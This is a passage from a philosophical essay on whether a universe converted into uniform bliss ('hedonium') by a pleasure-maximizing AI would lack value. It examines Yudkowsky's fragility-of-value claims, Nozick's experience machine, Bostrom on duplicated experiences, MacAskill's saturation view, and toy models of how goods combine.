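The assumptions matter more for an AI that just ended up liking pleasure a lot. Carlsmith considers an AI that gets 99 percent of the utility available to it from a small amount of resources and needs the galaxies only for the last 1 percent. With nothing else at stake, it would still take them. But if it gave even 2 percent weight to what people wanted, and people wanted the galaxies, it would do better to leave them. Such an AI would make some hedonium and leave room for much else. Carlsmith also thinks it is far from safe to assume that sophisticated agents will all end up maximizing a utility function. Researchers have looked for designs that pursue a goal without pushing it to the limit, such as "soft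 optimization" and "low impact", but the literature is small and the idea has proved elusive.

Dropping the other assumptions helps less. An AI with many values might still produce little of what people care about if its other values gave it more utility for the same resources. Variety doesn't guarantee value either, since the digits of pi and static on a screen also go on without repeating.

### Mild pleasure and varied pleasure

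Even a perfect pleasure maximizer might not build hedonium as most people picture it. In *The potatium shockwave*, the economist Philip Trammell (2019) argues that each further increase in pleasure takes more resources than the last. Self-replicating robots spreading through space would then do better to leave behind a mixture of mediocre experiences than to maximize pleasure on each planet before moving on. The title presumably alludes to "muzak and potatoes", the philosopher Derek Parfit's phrase for a life barely worth living.

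A made-up case shows how this works. Say that *w* hours of work on a planet produce 10√*w* units of pleasure and that reaching each planet takes an hour. A robot with 100 hours could spend one travelling and 99 working on a single planet, for about 99 units. If it instead visited 50 planets and worked for an hour on each, it would produce only 10 units per planet but 500 in total. This result depends on having enough planets in reach. If there were only four, the robot would do best to work for 24 hours on each, producing about 49 units per planet.

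Trammell makes a similar qualification. Within a finite period, spreading further out brings diminishing returns, so robots would generally bring planets closer to their peak. Cosmic expansion also favors this, because it limits how much an AI can ever reach. In any case, he challenges only the intensity of the pleasure. Knutsson's milder minds were already hedonium if the word means whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of resources, and a universe of mild pleasure has no more room for friendship or science than an ecstatic one.

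The greatest pleasure might also need variety. For people it often does, since even a favourite meal becomes less enjoyable when eaten every day. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay in favour of engineered bliss, discusses the pitfalls of wireheading, the production of pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system. It recommends combining bliss with a systematic exploration of different states of consciousness. If that combination produced the most pleasure, a pleasure maximizer would fill space with minds that explored those states.

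This would make hedonium more interesting but not much less uniform. Boredom requires memory, and an AI that designed minds from scratch could leave memory out. If variety turned out to be essential, the AI would find the sequence of experiences that gave the most pleasure for the resources it used, perhaps a thousand years long and full of surprises, and copy it everywhere. Differences between the copies would not in themselves add to the total pleasure. Minds would stay diverse only if, for some physical reason, different minds yielded more pleasure than copies of the best one. It's hard to see what that reason would be, apart from differences in local conditions such as the supply of energy.

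### Would human values do any better?

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, agrees that human values are complex but argues in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* that complex values can still lead to a simple universe. He imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human being and one more, a desire to fill the universe with orgasmium, which gives him orders of magnitude more utility than achieving any of his other goals. As long as he can't fill the universe this way, he seems almost exactly like a normal person. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe ends up very simple, although his values are at least as complex as anyone's.

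Wei Dai suspects that people may be more like the alien than they realize. Beyond some point, extra resources don't seem to add much to most of the things humans value. Someone who wants close friends, a beautiful home and an understanding of physics could have all of them without using up a galaxy. If only a few human desires are still unsatisfied after that, nearly all the remaining resources will go toward those few.

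For instance, suppose that friendship, knowledge and art are each worth up to 1,000 units, that each reaches its limit with one galaxy, and that pleasure is worth one unit per galaxy without limit. With 4 billion galaxies, the best plan uses one galaxy each for friendship, knowledge and art and turns the rest into hedonium. A pure pleasure maximizer would turn those three into hedonium too, and would lose less than a millionth of the available value. On these figures, premise 1 is true and premise 3 is badly wrong, because a universe of hedonium is almost exactly the best outcome by people's own values.

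The argument depends on which values scale. If knowledge kept growing in value and pleasure levelled off, the same reasoning would count against hedonium. A universe built around a few scaling values also needn't be simple. Wei Dai says he doesn't know whether only a few of his values scale, or what the future would look like if he could shape it to his desires. He also assumes that values add together. If a value that levels off instead multiplies one that doesn't, an AI can't safely leave it out.

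### Hedonium without hedonists

Perhaps hedonium could arise without a pleasure maximizer. In February 2024, Matthew Barnett wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, on the EA Forum, that economic consumption would probably do more than moral values to shape how the universe's resources are used. He has also argued that anything like hedonium would likely come mainly from agents pursuing their own happiness, or that of those they care about, and that with advanced technology they would optimize for happiness about as hard as a utilitarian would.

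Barnett extends this to AIs with goals that seem pointless. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, his longer treatment, compares an AI's desire to make a paperclip with a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch. He sees no more moral worth in the watch than in the paperclip, but either could satisfy a conscious being who wanted it. So a universe run by an AI that loves paperclips might contain some happiness, unlike the bare universe of premise 4. But an AI that cared only about the number of paperclips would have no reason to keep more minds than it needed to make paperclips.

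An AI safety researcher who debated Barnett on the EA Forum objected that selfish agents wouldn't create enough happiness to matter. He imagined a single AI that cared about its own happiness and had enough computing power to run more than 10<sup>50</sup> copies of itself. If it cared only about the one mind it already had, it would use very little of that power. It might instead decide that it wanted as many good experiences as possible, whoever had them, and run vast numbers of copies redesigned to have those experiences more efficiently. But the researcher said that this AI would have moved from selfishness to something like utilitarianism.

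Barnett replied that he saw no reason for altruism to be more intense than selfishness, and that an AI that made itself happy would add as much to total happiness as one that made another AI happy. That comparison holds for any two minds, but the researcher has the better argument about how many minds there would be. One being's happiness takes up a limited amount of matter, unless "one being" includes every copy it can make. Ten billion selfish people with superb technology might each build a small patch of hedonium and leave the rest of the universe alone.

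The researcher also described what might happen if people traded. Suppose people who compete for status own nine-tenths of all wealth and spend it on land on Earth or the most attractive stars. People who want to create as many good experiences as they can own the other tenth. Since the status-seekers have little use for raw computing power, the others could buy most of it cheaply. A minority that always wants more resources could then fill most of the universe without taking the village from the villagers or anything from anyone else.

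## What would a universe of uniform bliss lack?

If a minority of pleasure-lovers bought unwanted galaxies and turned them into hedonium, they would wrong nobody. Anyone who regretted the result would have to regret what those galaxies contained or lacked. Hedonium contains no friendships, science or music. Premise 2 depends on whether people value those things for their own sake.

A classical utilitarian can argue that people who examine their motives closely will find that they only wanted pleasure. This argument would undermine premise 2, but replying that human values are mistaken would not.

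### Variety

In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that losing any one of three human qualities, sympathy, boredom or consciousness, would remove most of the future's expected value. By boredom he mainly means the wish not to do the same thing over and over, rather than the unpleasant feeling that comes with it. He notes that this wish applies only to some things. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with the laws of physics staying the same. A physicist who grew tired of changing her beliefs to fit the evidence, and decided to believe an anonymous internet forum instead, would be making a mistake.

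Yudkowsky thinks repetition is fine at the lowest and highest levels of activity. The lowest level includes processes like breathing, which support everything else we do and have so few possible forms that we can't avoid repeating them. The highest includes activities like thinking, which stay the same only in the sense that an immense range of different thoughts all count as thinking. In between, people want a steady supply of novelty, and something is novel, roughly, if they can still learn from it. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever fails this test, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time.

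Yudkowsky also argues that this taste for novelty is a terminal value, meaning that people want new things even when they have no further use for them, however our ancestors came by the taste. Not every intelligent agent would share it. An agent that never tries anything new will miss better options, but a paperclip maximizer would explore only as long as exploring helped it make more paperclips. Early on it would put a lot of effort into finding better methods, and as discoveries became rarer it would spend more and more of its time using the best method it had. Yudkowsky suggests that aliens without a taste for novelty might spend their whole civilization on the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever made, or might turn themselves into orgasmium.

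Some early readers of the essay wondered whether the taste for variety was human or just Yudkowsky's. Plenty of people enjoy thousands of races of Mario Kart, or keep succeeding in business the same way year after year. But no two races are exactly the same, and even a devoted bowler might not want to repeat one identical throw forever.

*Value is Fragile* uses an endless replay to try to isolate this value, since the replayed experience might include love, music and a mathematical insight. The isolation is imperfect because a person can discover something only once. Every replay after the first contains no discovery, and people appalled by the case might be reacting to that.

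The utilitarian answers that nobody in the replay is bored, because a mind with no memory of earlier rounds would find the billionth as fresh as the first. Only an outsider who can compare the rounds would notice the repetition. Yudkowsky's own essay gives this answer some support. He imagines a conscious chess program that is perfectly content because every game looks different to it, until it gains access to its own code and sees the same routines run in the same order at every move, though the games are no more alike than before. He thinks a mind could reasonably choose not to be bored by that kind of self-knowledge, and a utilitarian can ask why the same advice wouldn't apply to the replay. Yudkowsky can say that the chess games differ at the middle level, where he thinks novelty counts, while the replays don't. That reply is consistent, but it implies that variety is valuable even if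 nobody notices it.

In *The Saturation View: some responses* (2026), MacAskill applies the question to a single life, asking whether you would choose an extremely long life with a wide range of wonderful experiences or the single best moment you could possibly have, repeated again and again. He thinks a lot of people would turn down the repetition, even leaving boredom aside. One of his readers would accept it. Offered something amazing or something slightly less amazing, with no memory of having had either, this reader would pick the amazing thing every time. The reader adds that people sometimes wish they could forget a film so they could see it for the first time again.

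Both choices seem sensible, yet someone who takes the best moment on offer each time ends up with the life that MacAskill expects people to refuse when they see it whole. A classical utilitarian has to trust the choices made one moment at a time, because classical utilitarianism treats the worth of a life as the sum of its moments. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a similar puzzle in *Goldfish-Pool Immortality* (2014), about an immortal who swims through the same pleasures without remembering the last lap. He asks whether a larger pool, with a wide diversity of experiences, would be better than a small one when the swimmer could never tell the difference.

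*Against Against Boredom*, a LessWrong post, uses a small model to explain what would be wrong with editing boredom out of people. In the model, an agent tries to keep as many future options open as it can. It feels pleasure when its options increase and pain when they shrink, on top of a constant level of feeling. Once the agent can't improve its position, only the constant is left. For humans the constant seems to be negative, which is why standing still feels bad. If an engineer made it positive, the agent could stand still in endless bliss with the same options as before. The writer objects that this would serve the agent's feelings and not its well-being. But the model assumes that well-being consists of having open options. A hedonist would reply that only feeling matters, so the engineer has made the agent better off.

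The hedonist Ben Bramble tries to account for the value of variety. He holds that pleasure is what makes a life go well but that purely repeated pleasures add nothing to it, so a life spent repeating one pleasure would be worth about as much as having it once. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) poses a dilemma for him. If repeated pains keep making a life worse while repeated pleasures stop making it better, pleasure and pain work in implausibly different ways. If repeated pains stop counting too, a life of eternal suffering can be just as good for someone as a life of eternal pleasure. It's also hard to see why someone who thinks that only feelings matter should discount a feeling because it has occurred before.

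### Contact with reality

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls hearing the futurist Greg Stock predict that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real joy. Yudkowsky told Stock he wouldn't take them. Stock said the pills would be so much more fun that science couldn't compete, and Yudkowsky replied that in that case he would make sure never to take them.

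Stock could say that people do science because it makes them happy, so a pill that made them happier would give them more of what they wanted. Yudkowsky grants that happiness follows from most of what people choose to do. But if he takes an ibuprofen for a headache while writing, the pill relieves his pain, yet his main reason for taking it may be to finish writing. To show that people value everything for the sake of happiness, one would have to show that happiness was the only result they cared about in each decision, not just one of the results or even the most important one.

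Yudkowsky also doesn't value things apart from anyone's experience. A screensaver that produced beautiful pictures nobody ever saw would be worth nothing to him. His intuition is that a discovery has its full value only if someone really makes it and someone takes joy in it. *Value is Fragile* removes one of these parts at a time. In one case, a mind feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but has done none of these things. In the other, a mind makes genuine discoveries but has no consciousness to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He finds both futures worthless or close to it. This goes further than his earlier view, which required both parts only for full value and so left room for the pill to be worth something.

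The older form of the pill is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You float in a tank while a machine stimulates your brain, so that you seem to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. Every two years you come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years of experiences. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in, and that they'd be right to. He gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob". And the machine confines us to a man-made reality with nothing deeper behind it.

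A hedonist replies that, as with the deceived wife, none of this makes any difference to someone who never finds out. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't enter such a simulated world even if he could take a pill to forget that he had, so he isn't just dreading finding out. The hedonist may still be right that something a person never experiences can't make their life go worse. But Yudkowsky evidently cares about something besides his own experiences, and if many other people do too, this reply doesn't refute premise 2.

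Nozick's objection to the experience machine, however, applies less well to hedonium. The person in the tank falsely believes that she has written a novel. A circuit that feels pleasure and does nothing else has no beliefs, so it can't be deceived. Applied to hedonium, the objection has to be that nobody there achieves or learns anything.

The philosopher Richard Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, raises a different objection, which doesn't depend on contact with reality. He believes that only experiences make a life go well, but that pleasure is just one of many things that make an experience good. He imagines a three-year-old who plugs into Nozick's machine to taste chocolate cake without interruption. At five she comes out, can't think of anything better, and signs up for two more years of cake, and then two more. Her choice is a poor one, but not because the cake is unreal,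 since a child who spent her life eating real cake without getting sick would miss just as much. Someone who used the machine to listen to Bach's violin sonatas would be wrong about where the sounds were coming from but, Kraut thinks, no worse off for it.

On this view hedonium's fault is narrowness. Its experience is even narrower than that of the child eating cake, who at least tastes chocolate. Kraut describes a concertgoer who looks forward to the unique sound of a new orchestra but gets the pleasure of the concert without the sound. He thinks she would be deeply disappointed. A hedonist can answer that a disappointed person isn't having the full pleasure of the concert, and that if she were, she'd have no complaint. But she wanted to hear the orchestra, and a hedonist who calls her satisfied has to explain why it doesn't matter that she didn't.

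### Freedom and other people

Yudkowsky judges a future by whether people got there by their own efforts, as well as by how they feel. He would think less of the result if an outside puppet master had arranged everything, even if nobody ever found out. He would also be disturbed if someone moved people into a simulation without telling them and replaced everyone they loved with mindless copies.

Utilitarians say that freedom and company are among the most reliable sources of happiness, and that this is enough to explain why we care about them. They can add that nobody in a hedonium universe is oppressed, because nobody there has a will to thwart. People who define freedom as not being interfered with can't say that hedonium lacks it, though they may find little comfort in that. Hedonium does lack freedom if freedom means making choices. It also lacks friendship on any definition, and although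 nobody there is lonely or betrayed, the same is true of a universe of paperclips.

### Lives

Some utilitarians picture the best future as a vast number of simulated people who make friends, learn skills and create art. The EA Forum post about hedonic utilitarians and the long-term future argues that pleasure has only been a proxy for happy lives, and that these utilitarians' view does not support this picture. When a man's girlfriend agrees to marry him, his joy depends on years of shared history, but a simulation could produce the same joy with far less computation by running that moment in a loop instead of running the years again.

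Simulating company may also take a lot of computation. If a thousand simulated people live together and each needs a mental model of everyone else, the computer has to maintain 999,000 models. It needs none of these if each person lives alone with some trees and rocks. Even if the isolated people were a little less happy, an AI might produce more total pleasure by simulating many more of them.

The post argues that a person who would give up maximizing pleasure if it meant endless copies of a butterfly sipping nectar already values something besides pleasure. This would be true even if nothing can feel pleasure without being conscious, and nothing can be conscious without memories and plans, so that the most efficient way to produce pleasure would be to create something like a life. The post compares pleasure to national income, which tends to rise along with how well people live. Suppose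 someone says that income is what fundamentally matters, but agrees that it wouldn't be worth pursuing if it rose without people living better. Then income was never what fundamentally mattered to them, even if in fact the two always rise together. I think this is the post's best argument, because it doesn't depend on predicting what hedonium would be like.

A utilitarian might accept the butterflies, since on this view lives are worth having only for the experiences in them. A reader of the post who leans toward hedonistic utilitarianism offered a more hopeful reply, expecting a mind's capacity for good experience to grow faster than the computing power it uses. If doubling the computing power tripled the pleasure, one double-sized mind would produce more pleasure than two ordinary ones. A pleasure maximizer would then build enormous, interconnected minds with immensely rich experiences,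 which would make for a much more appealing universe. But this is another hope about the facts, so the question about the butterflies applies to it as well. One could also say that pleasure counts only as part of a life, which avoids the problem but gives up the claim that pleasure is the only good. It might also mean that the pleasures of some animals don't count.

### The mollusc, the oyster and Haydn

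Philosophers have asked since antiquity whether pleasure alone makes a life good. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would be willing to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and would need nothing else. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without mind, memory, knowledge or true opinions. Protarchus wouldn't know that he was enjoying himself, wouldn't remember having done so, and couldn't work out that he would do so tomorrow. Socrates compares this to the life of a mollusc or an oyster. Protarchus can't choose such a life, and says the argument has left him speechless.

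The argument relies on Socrates and Protarchus's earlier agreement that nothing can be the good if it needs something added to it. Pleasure alone fails this test because Protarchus wants intelligence as well. Socrates then applies the same test to a life with complete wisdom and memory but no pleasure or pain, and Protarchus says nobody would choose that either. Yudkowsky's pair of minds, one with the joy of discovery and the other with the discoveries, has much the same structure.

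A hedonist can fairly reply that Protarchus doesn't need most of what Socrates takes away. Memory and foresight help us find pleasures and add some of their own, but Protarchus is already guaranteed the greatest pleasures for life. It is more troubling that he doesn't know he is enjoying himself, since one might doubt that a pleasure nobody is aware of is a pleasure at all. But one can feel pleasure without judging that one feels it, as a baby presumably does when it drinks warm milk.

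In *The Nature of Existence* (1927), the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared the life of an oyster-like creature, which has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain, with that of a human being who lives for a million years in full possession of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure. He concluded that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough. If the human life contains a million units of good a year, or a trillion in total, and the oyster-like life contains one unit a year, the two are equal after the oyster has lived a trillion years. After a million trillion years, the oyster's life contains a million times as much good. The case for hedonium uses the same arithmetic, but adds up small amounts of pleasure across space as well as time.

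Kraut rejects McTaggart's conclusion and looks for the mistake in the argument for it. Perhaps an oyster, which has no conception of itself as something that lasts, can have one good now and another later, but these never add up to a growing total. Perhaps its pleasure stops being good for it after a few years, or adds less and less, so that the total never passes some limit. Kraut prefers to say that human goods belong to a higher order, so that enough of them is better than any amount of the oyster's pleasure, much as a student who writes many C papers never becomes as good as one who writes a few A papers. He doesn't think this needs an explanation, because anyone who has experienced both kinds of good can see that it's true.

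Not all of these diagnoses strengthen the case against hedonium. The point about the oyster's sense of itself shows, at most, that its life doesn't get better for the oyster. Classical utilitarians add up pleasure across separate minds, so no single mind has to experience the total. The idea of higher goods would certainly count against hedonium, but it bears more on premise 3, which is about how much the bliss can make up for, than on what is missing.

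The best-known version today is Haydn and the oyster, from Roger Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). You are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you a choice of two. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

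Crisp doesn't think cases like this refute hedonism. In *Hedonism reconsidered* (2006), he urges philosophers to take it more seriously, and defends it against Nozick's machine and the charge that it is fit for swine. His oyster is also a slightly unfair stand-in for hedonium, because its pleasure is so faint. Some designs for hedonium would be just as mild, as Knutsson noted, but others would be ecstatic, and a person who chose Haydn's life over the oyster's might choose differently if the oyster were ecstatic too. Plato's mollusc avoids this problem, because Protarchus hesitates even when the life on offer has the greatest pleasures.

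### Does a second copy add anything?

Hedonium would probably consist of many identical minds, or at least minds with identical experiences. This raises the questions of how many experiences there would be and how much each would be worth. Bostrom (2006) addresses the first question in *Quantity of experience*. Suppose two brains are identical down to the last atom and are in the same conscious state. Duplication, as Bostrom calls it, is the thesis that there are two experiences that feel the same, while Unification is the thesis that both brains produce a single experience.

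If Unification is true, a trillion copies of one blissful moment would contain only one blissful moment, and the matter used for every copy after the first would be wasted. Bostrom argues for Duplication, mainly on ethical grounds. Unification has the hard-to-believe implication that copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain, so there would be no hedonistic objection to doing it.

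He strengthens the point with cosmology. If the universe is infinite, as the evidence at the time suggested, then every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification is true, nobody could then cause pain or pleasure, because each experience would exist already. Unification also implies that your brain might start producing an experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state that occurs nowhere else, and stop at 10:34.

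Unification would also undermine science. Suppose the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, most observers who measure it will see 2.7, but a few will see 3.1. We can trust our reading because it is the common one. But Unification counts each possible experience once, however many observers have it, so misleading readings would be as frequent as accurate ones. Together, these arguments make Duplication much more plausible, although the only explicit opinion Bostrom found in the literature, Arnold Zuboff's, favored Unification.

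Bostrom then asks when one experience becomes two. If someone slits a conscious computer's wires lengthwise, there is still one computer and one experience until a sheet of insulation goes between the halves. Bostrom places the doubling at that step, because there are then two computers that could behave differently if their inputs changed. The halves don't need to move apart. He also argues that a computer whose parts are unreliable but happen to behave perfectly can have a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of one. This would feel exactly like a whole experience, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two are.

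A pleasure maximizer building hedonium might try to save energy by running a million identical minds on the same circuits. If Bostrom is right, it could easily end up with one experience instead of a million, because the number of experiences depends on the number of independent computations.

Even if there are two experiences, the second might be worth less than the first. A LessWrong commenter who accepts Bostrom's count says there is no objective answer to whether you should prefer to have two copies of yourself. In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel asks whether a cosmos in which everything happens twice is twice as good as one in which it happens once. He recommends celebrating the possibility of endless repetition.

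MacAskill is less keen on repetition. He observes that many theories of population ethics imply that the best use of fixed resources is to make replicas of a small number of beings. *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft theory from his work with Christian Tarsney, avoids this because each additional experience of nearly the same type adds less value, and the total value for that type never passes a limit.

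Suppose *n* equally pleasant experiences of one type are together worth *Kn*/(*n* + *K*), where *K* is a million. The first and second each add almost exactly 1. The millionth adds only about a quarter as much, and the total stays below a million however many there are. A trillion blissful minds of one type would be worth just under a million, while a trillion spread evenly over a thousand types would be worth nearly a billion. These figures are invented, but they show why the theory behaves like the total view at small scales and departs from it in a universe of hedonium.

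Unlike Unification, the theory counts every copy as a separate experience and gives the early ones almost full value. It also treats near-copies much like exact ones. Under Unification, an AI could restore the full value of a trillion minds by changing the shade of a background object in each experience. MacAskill considered building his theory on Unification but decided against it because the best future would then have been a huge number of almost identical lives. The rule about pixels in Yudkowsky's video game has the same purpose.

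One of MacAskill's readers objects that telling someone a clone had the same good experience last week doesn't take the experience away from them. On MacAskill's theory, the experience is just as good for that person but adds less to the value of the world, and the real disagreement is about this second claim. Elliott Thornley points out that turning a uniform universe into a varied one can mean making some people's lives worse and nobody's better. *The Reified Referent* rejects the idea that a change can improve a world if no individual gains from it. And if repeated suffering, like repeated pleasure, counts for less and less, one more victim of torture might hardly make a world worse if it already has enough similar victims. MacAskill leaves open how his theory should treat suffering.

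He replies to Thornley that the same rule would forbid anyone to value art or the natural environment for its own sake. He adds that a person who chooses a varied life over one repeated moment also makes some of her moments less good than they could have been, and that perhaps, morally speaking, we are all living one life. One weakness of the comparison is that nobody lives through the whole of a varied universe, as a person does her own life. A mind that gives up the best possible moment for the sake of variety therefore never enjoys the rest of that variety.

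## Does lacking those things cancel the value of the bliss?

Someone who values friendship, discovery and freedom for their own sake might agree that hedonium has none of them and still think it is worth a great deal. A woman who loses her house and car in a flood is much poorer, but she still has her savings. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that without the other things, any amount of bliss is worth almost nothing.

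The complexity of value doesn't establish premise 3, because complexity concerns how many things people care about, while premise 3 concerns how those things combine. Someone who cares about a thousand things has very complex values, but if the worth of those things simply adds up, a future that leaves one out loses only that one's worth. Leaving one thing out can make a future worth nothing even when someone's values are fairly simple, for example if they care about only two things and the worth of those things multiplies.

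### Yudkowsky's single blow

Yudkowsky claims in *Value is Fragile* that some losses are each enough to destroy all value: "A single blow and all value shatters." Hedonium involves many losses at once, so it would be worthless if even one of them were of this kind.

The essay contains little argument for the claim. Yudkowsky says that a full defence would draw on three quarters of his posts for the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and that for now he will just state the conclusion. The arguments he does sketch mostly concern a different kind of fragility, which is that an AI won't recover a value it lacks. He thinks a superintelligence built without a taste for novelty wouldn't notice the mistake and correct itself, because once a goal system loses the part that represents a value, it has no motive to restore it. These are good reasons to think that whatever designers leave out of an AI will stay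 out, but they would be equally good if each omission reduced the future's value by one percent.

Yudkowsky uses imagined futures to show that losing one thing of value can make a future worthless. The most convincing is one where an unconscious machine makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys. If that future is worth nothing, consciousness works like a multiplier, because without it even real discoveries don't count. But hedonium is conscious. Someone could hold that nothing matters unless somebody is conscious, and that the goods conscious beings can have add up. On that view, paperclips are worth nothing because nobody is conscious, and hedonium is worth whatever its pleasure is worth.

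Yudkowsky describes the future of false feelings more mildly, as dull and repetitive. Near the end of the essay, he says he would prefer to paperclips a civilization that learns, discovers and chooses freely, with sentient beings who have varied, enjoyable experiences that involve more than inner feelings. Hedonium has the sentience and enjoyment, while paperclips have none of these features.

### Adding, multiplying and the cases in between

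The answer depends heavily on how goods combine, as an invented example shows. Suppose three things are valuable and matter equally: pleasure, variety and contact with reality. A civilization has 100 units of resources, and each unit produces one unit of any good. In a mixed future, the civilization divides its resources evenly and gets 33.3 units of each good. Hedonium has 100 units of pleasure and nothing else. The paperclip universe has none of the three goods.

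Economists have a standard formula for goods that can partly replace one another. If *x* is the amount of each good and *w* is its weight, here one third, the value of a future is

V = (Σ *w*·*x*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

ρ (rho) sets how well plenty of one good makes up for a lack of another. At ρ = 1 it makes up for it fully, and V is the average of the three amounts. At ρ = ½, you take the square root of each amount, average the roots and square the result. For hedonium the roots are 10, 0 and 0, which average 3.33, so V is 11.1. As ρ approaches 0, V approaches the cube root of the three amounts multiplied together, which is zero if any one of them is zero.

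| How the goods combine | Mixed future | Hedonium | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add (ρ = 1) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| ρ = ½ | 33.3 | 11.1 | 0 |
| ρ = 1/10 | 33.3 | 0.0017 | 0 |
| They multiply (ρ approaches 0) | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |

If the goods add, hedonium is exactly as good as the mixed future and premise 3 is false. At ρ = ½, hedonium is worth a third as much as the mixed future, but still far more than paperclips. At ρ = 1/10, it is worth about one twenty-thousandth as much as the mixed future, and someone with those values could fairly say that hedonium has almost no value compared with what was possible. But hedonium and paperclips are equal in value only if the goods multiply.

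Hedonium is by definition the most efficient way to produce pleasure, but the comparison so far has assumed that it produces no more per unit of resources than the mixed future does. Suppose instead that it produces *k* times as much, and that the mixed future can't match this because its pleasures come with friends and conversation. If the goods add, hedonium is better as soon as *k* exceeds 1. At ρ = ½ it is better once *k* exceeds 3, and at ρ = 1/10 once *k* exceeds about 20,000. If the goods multiply, it is never better. Nobody knows what *k* would be. In the earlier village example it was 60, which would be enough to make hedonium better at any ρ above about 0.21.

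Premise 3 includes the words "however much pleasure it holds", so it requires multiplication, or some other rule that gives zero whenever a good is missing. Without such a rule, a large enough *k* makes up for any gap.

Complexity can matter here. At ρ = ½, hedonium is worth a third of the mixed future if there are three goods, a tenth if there are ten and a hundredth if there are a hundred. If the goods' values simply add up, the number of goods makes no difference. So a long list of values can make hedonium worth far less than the mixed future, but only if plenty of one good is already a weak substitute for the others.

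Under multiplication, if 98 units of the hedonium universe's resources go to pleasure and one each to variety and contact with reality, with *k* back at 1, its value jumps from 0 to 4.6, about 14 percent of the mixed future's. This implies that a few inhabited regions would give value to bliss in galaxies their people never visit, which is hard to believe. Multiplication is easier to accept within a single mind or a single life, where the goods belong to the same person. The values of different lives could then be added together, and each mind in the hedonium would contribute zero.

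### Wholes and their parts

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave the classic reason for denying that goods simply add. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that the value of a whole bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. Moore thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little or no value, and that the same is true of bare awareness, but that awareness of a beautiful object could be very valuable. He ranked the enjoyment of beauty and affection between people as by far the greatest goods we know.

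Joy at a real discovery may be an organic unity too. That would explain why Yudkowsky can find little value in the feeling of discovery alone, or in a discovery that nobody feels, but a great deal in the two together.

But organic unities don't make hedonium worthless. Moore held that a part has the same value of its own inside or outside the whole, and that the whole has something extra. Suppose that in the worked example every unit of any good is worth 0.01 by itself, and that the mixed future gets a further 33.3 from the way its goods combine. The mixed future is then worth 34.3 and hedonium is worth 1. If hedonium yields more than 34.3 times as much pleasure per unit of resources, it is still the better future. Ruling this out requires the value of pleasure by itself to be exactly zero. Moore didn't go that far, since he thought that consciousness of pleasure, however intense, was no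 great good by itself but might have some slight value.

One could hold instead that pleasure is good only when other things come with it. Some pleasures do seem to need conditions, since a torturer's pleasure in his work doesn't obviously make the world better. But he is enjoying something terrible, whereas hedonium isn't enjoying anything in particular. A newborn baby drinking milk is a closer comparison. She has no friends and almost no knowledge, and she hasn't chosen anything. If her contentment is still worth something, pleasure can have value without most of the goods that hedonium lacks. A defender of the condition could answer that the baby's life will later contain those goods. But that answer would imply that it doesn't matter at all whether a baby who will live only a day spends that day content, which is very hard to accept.

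Pain is also a problem for the view that these goods multiply. A universe of uniform agony would lack friendship, variety and knowledge just as hedonium does. If their absence makes the bliss worthless, it should also make a universe of agony no worse than an empty one. So anyone who thinks the goods multiply has to say that pain counts by itself and pleasure doesn't. Moore accepted a version of this, since he thought intense pain was a great evil by itself. The position is consistent, but it is a specific claim about pleasure and pain that doesn't follow from the general idea that a whole may be worth more than its parts.

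Other critics would reject the formula at every value of ρ. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to MacAskill's saturation view for treating the possible kinds of experience as a map that someone could measure and score. According to this critique, value comes from people working out in their own lives what is worth caring about, and nobody can write that down and compute it. If so, hedonium lacks the activity that makes anything valuable, which would be enough to support premise 3 without any multiplication. But the newborn hasn't worked out what is worth caring about either, so the critique's defenders have to explain why her contentment matters.

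### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a more general case for multiplication. They suggest that one flaw could undo much of the appeal of an otherwise great future, on many moral views, because the value of a future may be the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity, and so could a future of diverse, happy drones because it lacks autonomy. If value is such a product, a future with none of one factor has no value, however much it has of the others.

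The toy model in *No Easy Eutopia* gives each factor a random score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely and no factor affecting another. A future's score is the product of its factor scores. Each factor averages one half, so the product of *N* factors averages 1 divided by 2<sup>*N*</sup>, or about 0.03 for five factors. With five factors, half of all futures score below 0.01, a future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9 percent of them scores 0.48. A single very low score keeps the product low even when the others are high. Moorhouse and MacAskill list six scores, 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of 0.021.

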